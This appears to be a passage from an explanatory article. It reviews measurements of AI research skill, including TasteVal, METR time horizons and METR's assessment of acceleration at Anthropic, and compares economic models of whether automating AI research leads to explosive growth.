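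Some experiments have to follow one another, which may cap the growth rate however many researchers there are. Very rapid progress could also destroy the incentive to invest in inventions, because inventors profit only until someone improves on their work. In one model by Aghion and colleagues, automating part of the research process lowers growth for this reason. Productivity may also depend on what people learn from making and using things, in which case virtual researchers would run short of new information unless the rest of the economy grew too.

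The argument about profits is probably the weakest of the three for a company using AI to improve its own models, because the company can keep the gains from replacing its own product. The need for experience is harder to dismiss. A laboratory can copy an AI researcher in minutes, but it may have to wait years to learn how a drug affects patients or how a bridge ages. Software research needs less waiting, so a loop confined to AI software could accelerate well before the wider economy does.

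## How fast AI research skill is improving, and from what

Economists have to infer human researchers' skill from schooling or pay, but several groups now measure AI systems' research skill directly by giving them research problems and scoring the results. On these tests, AI skill has been rising far faster than human skill did in the twentieth century. It is less clear how much of the rise comes from research ideas, which would feed back into further improvement, and how much from larger computers.

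### Research skill in chip hours

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well AI systems choose experiments and learn from the results. It has eight open-ended tasks on subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist malicious prompts. The model under test describes an experiment in words. A second model, the same in every run, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia chip and returns the results. The model under test then plans its next experiment, and the cycle repeats for up to 40 hours of chip time.

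For comparison, 24 experts attempted the tasks with the same coding model and the same budget, and at least two experts attempted each task. They had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn compared models with the best human attempt at each task. A model that reaches that attempt's final score in 20 hours instead of 40 has an efficiency of 2.

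Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models, had an efficiency of 2.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, and the experts' cost $9,123. The efficiency of leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

The models' final scores rose much more slowly. Relative to the experts' scores, they doubled every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no acceleration. Both figures can be right if progress slows during a run, because a large gain in efficiency may then mean only slightly better results. For example, if the score rises with the fifth root of chip time, a researcher whose score is 15 percent higher at every point reaches any given score in half the time.

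Every task also comes with a quick, reliable score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule on four tasks, the efficiency of the two models they tested fell by half or slightly more, although four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The models were also worse than the experts at judging whether a result was meaningful. The strongest experts first measured how much results varied by chance and then ignored any smaller gain. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check its result.

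Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 model solutions and found no newly invented component in any of them. The experts' solutions had none either, so the test does not show that people are better at inventing. Forty hours on one chip may be too little for anyone to invent a new component.

### Longer tasks and weaker judgment

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of the tasks a model can complete. As its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR times skilled professionals on a set of software, machine-learning and security tasks, then estimates a model's time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. That figure refers to how long the tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster.

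In January, METR (2026) estimated that the horizon had doubled every 131 days for models released since 2023, and every 197 days over the whole record, which begins in 2019. By May the best models could do so many of the tasks that METR called any measurement above 16 hours unreliable.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues extended the test in November with much longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

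The doubling time of METR's time horizon seems fairly reliable. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the times recorded for humans changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, although the horizons themselves could shift by a factor of 2.3. But *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI systems, so a tenfold increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

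Models did worse on METR's new tasks that require judgment. When asked to design new tests of AI systems, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful, Newsroom America reports. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist whom Newsroom America cites, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests but said a fuller understanding would take much more work.

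### Why the units do not match

Over much of the twentieth century, rising schooling made the average American worker about half a percent more skilled each year. The table compares this rate with the AI measurements.

| | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| Skill of the American workforce | 139 years | 0.5% |
| Final score on TasteVal | 14.6 months | 77% |
| METR time horizon, models since 2023 | 131 days | 590% |
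| Efficiency on TasteVal since December 2025 | 3 months | 1,500% |

Only the human figure is in efficiency units, where skill and the number of workers are interchangeable. A longer time horizon can't be exchanged for more models in the same way. A model with a ten-hour horizon might be worth far more than ten models with one-hour horizons, because the ten might never finish a long task together. If the work divides easily into short pieces, the ten-hour model might be worth much less than the ten.

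TasteVal's efficiency is closer to the quantity used in growth models, because it multiplies an input to research. But that input is chip time, not researchers, so the value of greater efficiency depends on how much research relies on experiments. If research output rose with the square root of experimental computing power, a 16-fold gain in efficiency would raise output only fourfold. Jaffe and Sherburn also gave every model its research problem, although choosing a good problem is a large part of a researcher's skill.

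The human figure comes from pay, which reflects everything an employer values in a worker. A comparable figure for AI would have to cover all of research, including the parts models do badly. If those parts are weak links, which limit overall output, they matter more than the average. Some skills are improving slowly even within TasteVal. Models have closed about half the gap between a naive guess at an experiment's result and the best possible prediction, and on the current trend they would reach 90 percent in October 2030.

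Even so, the slowest AI measure in the table would have to overstate the growth of research skill more than a hundredfold to bring AI down to the human rate.

### Ideas or computing power?

A better training method creates a feedback loop, because the model it produces helps find the next method sooner. Buying more chips also produces a better model that speeds up research, but the next gain of the same kind requires another purchase. Computing power becomes part of the loop only if AI helps produce it, for example by designing better chips or earning the money to buy them.

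The trends on TasteVal and in METR's time horizons reflect both better methods and more chips, because developers have used both. More computing power can also increase research skill after training. When Jaffe and Sherburn made an older model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments, its efficiency rose by an estimated 38 percent, equal to about six weeks of the recent trend, and its costs rose by 53 percent. The estimate is so uncertain that the true efficiency gain could be zero.

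In 2024, Anson Ho and colleagues made the best-known attempt to separate the contribution of ideas from that of computing power, using more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Efficiency therefore doubled about 1.5 times a year. Over a similar period, the computing power used to train leading models doubled about twice a year, so algorithms accounted for a little over two fifths of the combined growth. Ho and colleagues also concluded that computing power had contributed more than algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues report a 700-fold saving since GPT-2, which implies a similar pace, with a halving about every nine months.

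Hans Gundlach and colleagues challenged this picture in 2025. The earlier work implied that algorithms had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team tested important innovations on small models and surveyed the literature for others, but could explain less than a 100-fold gain this way. Most of the rest came from the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, whose advantage over older designs grows with computing power. Including the transformer, they could account for about a 6,900-fold gain.

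For small models, new ideas halved the computing needed at best about every 20 months. The larger gains also required larger computers. A developer with a fixed stock of chips might therefore get much less from new ideas than the historical average suggests.

Parker Whitfill and colleagues went further the same year with a model in which computing power improves AI directly and also runs the experiments that produce better algorithms, so time horizons grow in proportion to computing power. They calculated that if OpenAI's computing power grew only as fast as the company projected, AI systems might become able to do month-long tasks with 80 percent reliability seven years later than if the trend continued. But the model assumes that software alone cannot drive an explosion, so it is not evidence against one.

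Researchers disagree most about what would happen if computing power stopped growing. Ho's estimate suggests that efficiency could still double every eight months, while Gundlach's suggests that doubling would take more than twice as long, at least for small models. In Whitfill's model, time horizons would stop growing. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds that published estimates of efficiency growth differ about tenfold. Historical data alone may never resolve the disagreement, because computing power, research staff and algorithms all grew together.

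The newest evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, reviewing internal data and interviewing researchers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. On well-specified tasks, Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, although METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for most of the current speed-up, perhaps 80 percent.

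The speed-up is only 1.4 times when METR includes models from all developers. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old rate, but that its unreleased models do not.

If METR is right, better AI researchers are already producing faster progress, but this does not show what made them better. Training compute can account for much of an improvement even if it grows no faster than before, and it presumably contributed to the skill of the models that helped Anthropic's staff. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, suggests that part of the acceleration came from AI progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding success. That part would not be feedback from better researchers.

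### What would count as measuring the feedback

To measure χ, the feedback from ideas to researcher skill, a developer could train two models on the same chips and data, using its training methods from two dates. It would then give both models real research and find out how many copies of the older model match one copy of the newer. If the stock of ideas had grown fourfold between those dates and the newer model did the work of two older ones, each 1 percent rise in ideas would raise skill by about 0.5 percent.

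That figure would be χ/(1 − θ), the eventual response of skill to ideas, which is the quantity needed in the condition for explosive growth. Estimating χ alone would require another control, because newer models may learn from material that earlier models wrote, and this benefit belongs to θ, the returns to existing skill.

Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. The closest estimates use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues use speed-ups reported by AI engineers to calculate that each extra point on the index has raised research productivity by about 9 percent since coding agents arrived, and they think the figure has been rising. Jaffe and Sherburn's results imply that each point has raised efficiency with experiments by about 16 percent since December 2025. Both estimates link capability to research, but neither measures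 how much of the capability came from ideas.

Davidson thinks METR's findings strengthen the evidence that more capable models supply much more research labour. He is less sure that extra labour can keep speeding up progress without more chips for experiments. A twofold speed-up makes it unlikely that there has been a severe shortage of experiments so far, but one could still appear later.

Anthropic may already have much of the missing information. METR saw estimates of Anthropic's algorithmic progress, but Anthropic redacted them, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. Cunningham and colleagues want AI companies to publish how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances comes from AI.

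## What calibrated models predict when AI does the research

Nobody has measured how strongly better ideas improve AI researchers, so economists have to rely on assumptions to predict how automated research would affect growth. Three papers from 2026 make such predictions with models calibrated to real data, and their results differ widely. In one, American growth rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, unless machines everywhere start to improve as fast as computers have. In another, growth becomes infinite within six years. In the third, AI progress explodes in about half of the simulations. The papers disagree mostly about how quickly AI takes over tasks from people and how much the remaining human tasks hold back everything else.

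### Weak links

Weak links are the essential tasks that limit total output. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) points out that we each have 100 million times as many transistors on our desks as people had in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017) took the idea of weak links from William Baumol's work on "cost disease", the tendency of slowly improving work to take up a growing share of costs.

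How much weak links matter depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, written q here. If q is 1 or more, doing a single task infinitely well makes total output infinite. If q is below 1, output stays finite until machines can do everything. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, show that if machines did a share c of the economy's work infinitely well, and nothing else changed, output would be multiplied by

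(1/(1 − c))^(q/(1 − q))

The table shows this formula's results for software and for all cognitive work, assuming that cognitive work is half of paid work and so a third of the economy.

| Gain in output | q = 0.3 | q = 0.5 | q = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite software (c = 2%) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Infinite cognitive work (c = 1/3) | 19% | 50% | 240% |

These gains are surprisingly small, partly because the formula assumes that everyone keeps doing the same work, even the people whose tasks machines have taken over. If those people all moved into the remaining human tasks and did them equally well, the gain would be nearly 50 percent instead of 19 percent. Firms would probably also build more machines for the other tasks, which would raise output further. The table is more useful for showing why the gain is finite than for predicting its size.

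Jones and Tonetti set q at 0.3, based partly on estimates of how easily firms can replace workers with machines. Those estimates mostly fall between 0.3 and 0.7, and q should be lower than they are. Jones and Tonetti also point to the share of American income that goes to computers and other information technology. It rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though the amount of computing has grown enormously. If computing could easily replace other inputs, its share should have risen.

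### What machines have added since 1950

Jones and Tonetti treat AI as the latest stage of a long process of automation. In their model, either people or machines can do each task, and a firm switches to machines when they become cheaper. Productivity rises as machines keep getting cheaper after the switch. The switch itself adds nothing, because at that moment both cost the same. If a task costs $100 either way on the day of the switch, and machines then get 4 percent cheaper every year while the cost of using people stays the same, the task costs about $66 ten years later.

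Growth in total factor productivity therefore has two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline combines people's improvement at given tasks with every other source of productivity. For American private business since 1950, the figures are roughly 1.2 = −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. In the five industries that Jones and Tonetti studied separately, the gap ranges from 3.2 points in agriculture to 9.5 in computers.

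The baseline of about zero excludes the gains from a century of rising education, because the official productivity figures have already subtracted them. It measures only how much better people with the same schooling have become at the same tasks. Jones and Tonetti guess that a graduate today would not be much better than one from 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

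To separate the role of machines from that of people, Jones and Tonetti needed to know what share of tasks had been automated in each decade. No such figures existed, so they used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to estimate them. For each industry, it listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that already existed in 1950 and that people could in principle do, then estimated how far each had been automated in each decade. By this measure, machines did a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023, taking over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks every year. Jones and Tonetti also had to assume that firms tend to automate the tasks on which labour costs are higher than average.

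They then asked what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but existing machines had kept improving. At least 87 percent of TFP growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. Machines would have become very good at a third of the tasks, but those tasks would have become so cheap that further improvement would hardly have mattered. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, but it actually rose to 42 percent.

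The 87 percent depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the 3.6-point gap between machines and people shrinks to 0.1, and almost all the growth moves into the baseline. Changing q matters less, since setting it to 0.1 still leaves a gap of 2.2 points and a loss of 57 percent. In an earlier draft, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key weak link in their results. Their published prompt for the car industry includes an instruction to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task, apparently left over from the agriculture prompt. Machines have almost certainly improved faster than people, but the exact figures are much less certain.

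### Slow growth or an explosion after forty years

The second half of the paper simulates the future. New ideas improve machines, so firms automate more tasks, including research tasks, and the extra output funds more research. Jones and Tonetti call this a flywheel. They set λ at 1 and β at 3, let the population grow by 1 percent a year, and assume that research receives a constant share of output.

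The model has two calibrations. In the first, AI continues the historical pattern of private business, and a 1 percent rise in ideas makes machines about 4.1 percent more productive. In the second, machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, and the same rise in ideas makes them about 10 percent more productive. In both, that rise makes people only 0.5 percent more productive.

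Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the whole loop:

strength = (λ/β) × (response of people + response of machines × capital's share/labour's share)

Capital's share settles near 36 percent, so the ratio of the shares is about 0.57. The strength is then (1/3) × (0.5 + 4.13 × 0.57), or 0.95, in the first calibration and 2.06 in the second. Growth is explosive when the strength exceeds 1, which happens only in the second calibration.

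At 0.95, growth eventually settles at 19 percent a year but reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is just 13 percent higher than it would have been with constant growth. The first 75 years also look the same whether machines eventually do every task or people must always do 3 percent of them.

At 2.06, growth passes 6 percent by 2030, approaches 10 percent by 2040 and becomes infinite shortly before 2060. If people must always do some essential tasks, growth instead eventually falls back to 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people improve. The simulation starts in 2020 with growth already at 4.2 percent, about twice the real figure, so 2060 is best read as roughly 40 years after machines everywhere begin to improve as fast as computers have.

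These numbers have changed from draft to draft. In January 2026 the gap between machines and people was 5 points instead of 3, and the strength of the loop in the main calibration was above 1, so growth would eventually have exploded even without a break from the past. By March the loop's strength was 0.95. Predictions for the nearer future changed much less. The extra income in 2060 fell from 19 to 13 percent. In slides from a talk in May, Jones put it at 15 percent and raised growth in 2040 in the fast scenario from about 10 to 13 percent. Near the threshold, a small revision to the data can change whether the model predicts an eventual explosion, but it has little effect on the next few decades.

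### Feedback between kinds of research

Jones and Tonetti treat research as a single activity. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, divide it into sectors, where progress in one speeds up progress in others. Better software makes chip design faster, and better chips let software researchers run more experiments. Ideas get harder to find in every sector, so progress in any one alone might fade, but the sectors together might sustain explosive growth.

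Suppose a 1 percent improvement in software eventually leads to a further 0.8 percent improvement. With only this feedback, successive improvements shrink, from 1 percent to 0.8 to 0.64 and so on. Now suppose 1 percent better software also leads to 0.5 percent better chips, and 1 percent better chips lead to 0.5 percent better software. The route through chips adds 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, which brings the total response to 1.05. Because this is above 1, growth becomes explosive.

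Higher output creates another feedback loop by paying for more research in every sector. Growth is explosive if the two kinds of feedback together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues find that growth reaches infinity within six years if AI does all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors.

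The simulation assumes that software research has already been automated, so the six years do not include the time needed to automate it. Davidson and colleagues also report that the result holds despite bottlenecks if AI takes over tasks fast enough. That condition is demanding, because slow automation is what holds growth down in Jones and Tonetti's first calibration.

The infinity also arises partly because the equations make growth depend on a power of A. Ord shows that if dA/dt is instead proportional to A × log(A), the growth rate itself rises by a constant percentage every year. It might double every two years, for example, and keep rising forever without becoming infinite on any date, though the difference would hardly matter to people living through the first few doublings.

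### When many weak researchers cannot replace a strong one

The standard equation for ideas measures researchers in efficiency units, so enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli thinks this is implausible for AI research. It would mean enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. It would also mean enough copies of a weak AI model could replace a much better one.

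The objection also applies to human researchers, but it matters less for them. If average skill rises by half a percent a year, it makes little difference whether a laboratory hires slightly better people or slightly more of them. The choice between a better model and more copies can make a large difference to a developer that can run a million copies of the same model.

Tadepalli therefore divides AI research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work each chip does on those tasks. In the model, the number of chips and the number of human researchers never change, and AI progress explodes only if both of these conditions hold:

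efficiency: λ·η > β

capability: λ·μ > (1 − q)·β

A 1 percent improvement in AI technology raises efficiency by η percent and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ percent. As before, λ and β describe duplication and difficulty, and q is the elasticity between tasks.

Making AI more efficient is not enough on its own, because research would still be held up by the tasks that only people can do. Increasing the number of tasks AI can do is not enough on its own either, because the same computing power is spread over more tasks. If a laboratory has 100 chips, each task gets two chips when AI can do 50 tasks, but only one when it can do 100. People can then concentrate on fewer tasks, but the total amount of research labour has not grown. Greater efficiency makes it grow, much as population growth does in models with human researchers.

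#### What the data imply

AI technology has no natural unit, so Tadepalli measures returns to research. Returns of 1 mean that each doubling of research effort doubles efficiency, which provides just enough extra AI labour for the next doubling. If returns are above 1, progress accelerates.

Efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and the staff of leading laboratories about 2.4-fold, which gives returns of 1.07, with a 95 percent interval from 0.45 to 2.52. The efficiency figure combines four estimates that differ widely. For instance, the computing needed to reach a given score on a set of graduate-level science questions has fallen 3.2-fold a year, but the algorithmic gains that do not depend on building larger models are only about 9 percent a year.

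The estimate of 1.07 for returns is probably too high, because it counts staff as the only research input. Laboratories' computing power was growing at the same time. If computing power made up half of research effort and grew fourfold a year, the estimate would fall to about 0.8, and the condition for an explosion would not be met.

For capability, Tadepalli starts with METR's time horizon and attributes 46 percent of its growth to better algorithms. Tadepalli then estimates how much work consists of tasks longer than that horizon. In METR's own set of tasks, each doubling of the horizon puts roughly 60 percent of the remaining human work within AI's reach. With q at 0.61, the returns are 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

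METR chose tasks it could set and time, so they may include too few of the very long or open-ended projects that make up real research. But the estimate could be lower and still support the conclusion. Even at the low end of Tadepalli's range, where each doubling of the horizon covers only 30 percent of the remaining work, the returns would be about 1.4.

Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different values of the uncertain inputs. AI progress exploded in 49 percent of them. In 37 percent, capability improved fast enough for an explosion but efficiency did not. In 7 percent only efficiency did, and in 7 percent neither did. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 percent as a probability, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The result depends most on how fast efficiency grows. No simulations exploded in the fifth where it grew slowest, while 85 percent did in the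 fifth where it grew fastest.

An explosion in this model could also start very gently. With returns of 1.07, each doubling of cumulative research eventually raises the growth rate by only about 5 percent, say from 100 percent a year to 105. With returns of 2.21, the upper end of the interval for the weaker of the two returns, each doubling would more than double the growth rate.

Two simplifications in the model could change the answer. It omits the computing power needed for experiments, which might stop an explosion. It also treats AI that is better than any human at a task, such as choosing research directions, as merely more efficient. Quantity can therefore still replace quality within a single task, so the objection about first-year students still applies there. Tadepalli accepts this substitution as more plausible for one task than for research as a whole.

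Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised the productivity of AI research by at least 15 percent. They estimate the increase at 9 percent, which is not yet enough. TasteVal's 16 percent is just above the threshold, but it covers only the choice and interpretation of experiments. The result from Cunningham and colleagues is compatible with Tadepalli's because Tadepalli considers what happens as the human share of research shrinks towards zero, and people still do much of the work today.

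### Why the answers differ

| | Jones and Tonetti | Davidson and colleagues | Tadepalli |
|---|---|---|---|
| What might explode | The whole economy | The whole economy | AI progress |
| Elasticity between tasks | 0.3 | Bottlenecks matter less if automation is fast | 0.61, range 0 to 0.83 |
| Automation | Follows from past trends | All software research, 5% elsewhere | Follows from METR's time horizons |
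| Research inputs | A fixed share of growing output | Grow with output | Fixed chips and staff |
| Main data | U.S. productivity, ChatGPT's estimates of automation | Trends in AI progress | AI efficiency, time horizons, laboratory staff |
| Result | 2.5% growth by 2075, or infinite growth before 2060 | Infinite growth within six years | Explosion in 49% of simulations |

The speed of automation accounts for most of the gap. At Jones and Tonetti's starting rates, the share of tasks that only people can do halves in about 41 years in the slow calibration and 17 in the fast one. Tadepalli's figures imply that the human share of AI research halves about every seven months through better algorithms alone. Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research from the start.

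Some of that difference is reasonable, because the models cover different work. A laboratory can test a new algorithm within hours, while the whole economy includes jobs that Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep for decades, such as rewiring an old building or running a kindergarten class. In his May slides, Jones uses driverless cars as an example of slow progress, more than 20 years after a well-known 2005 race for them.

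Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that past automation is a poor guide, because earlier machines each did one job, while AI systems can now carry what they learn from one task to another. Jones and Tonetti's industry data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much of this. The post forecasts robots that can do general work as well as people by around 2030, and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. After that, the weak links would be things like energy instead of human labour.

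The objection to the historical trend is a good one, and the fast calibration, which also relies on an industry's past, only partly answers it. But the forecast for robots has much less evidence behind it. It assumes that METR's trend in software tasks will carry over to physical ones, and AI's growing ability to do a programmer's work does not show that it will soon be able to rewire a house.

The strength of Jones and Tonetti's loop also depends on the elasticity between tasks, q. Their approximate formula for the strength divides the automation rate by 1 − q. If q were Tadepalli's 0.61 instead of 0.3, the strength in the slow calibration would rise from about 1 to 1.6, and growth would eventually explode in that calibration too. But 0.61 does not fit Jones and Tonetti's historical data. With ChatGPT's estimates of past automation, it would mean that all other sources of productivity, including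 people's skill at given tasks, had shrunk by about 2 percent a year since 1950. Either ChatGPT overstates past automation, or tasks in the economy are harder to substitute than 0.61 implies. The elasticity between research tasks might be different.

The models also differ in what can grow. An explosion in Tadepalli's model needs no new chips, so it could happen faster than anyone can build factories. In the other two, higher output pays for more research, which strengthens the feedback loop but makes its speed depend on how quickly the rest of the economy can expand.

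### Explosive AI progress without explosive growth

Tadepalli's 49 percent refers to AI progress, and an explosion there would not necessarily cause one in the wider economy. Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, such as improving AI algorithms, from the broad ones that most work requires. If only the narrow capabilities improved quickly, AI progress would look explosive on research benchmarks but hardly show up in national income.

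Jones estimates that even unlimited software would raise American output by about 2 percent if it left everything else unchanged. AI that could do all cognitive work would raise output far more. A gain of 19 percent spread over ten years would add about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth, nearly doubling it for that decade, and a gain of nearly 50 percent would almost triple it. Both gains are level effects, so growth would fall back afterwards unless machines also took over physical work or AI kept making the remaining human tasks easier to automate.

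AI could have large consequences even if its effect on growth is modest. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), which discusses Jones's essay, suggests that AI could speed up research on diseases such as cancer, a benefit that discussions of jobs and output tend to neglect. Jones adds that weak links may delay the gains from AI but bring some of the dangers forward. A large rise in output requires strengthening nearly every link in the chain, while someone using AI to do harm, for example by hacking the financial system, only has to break one.
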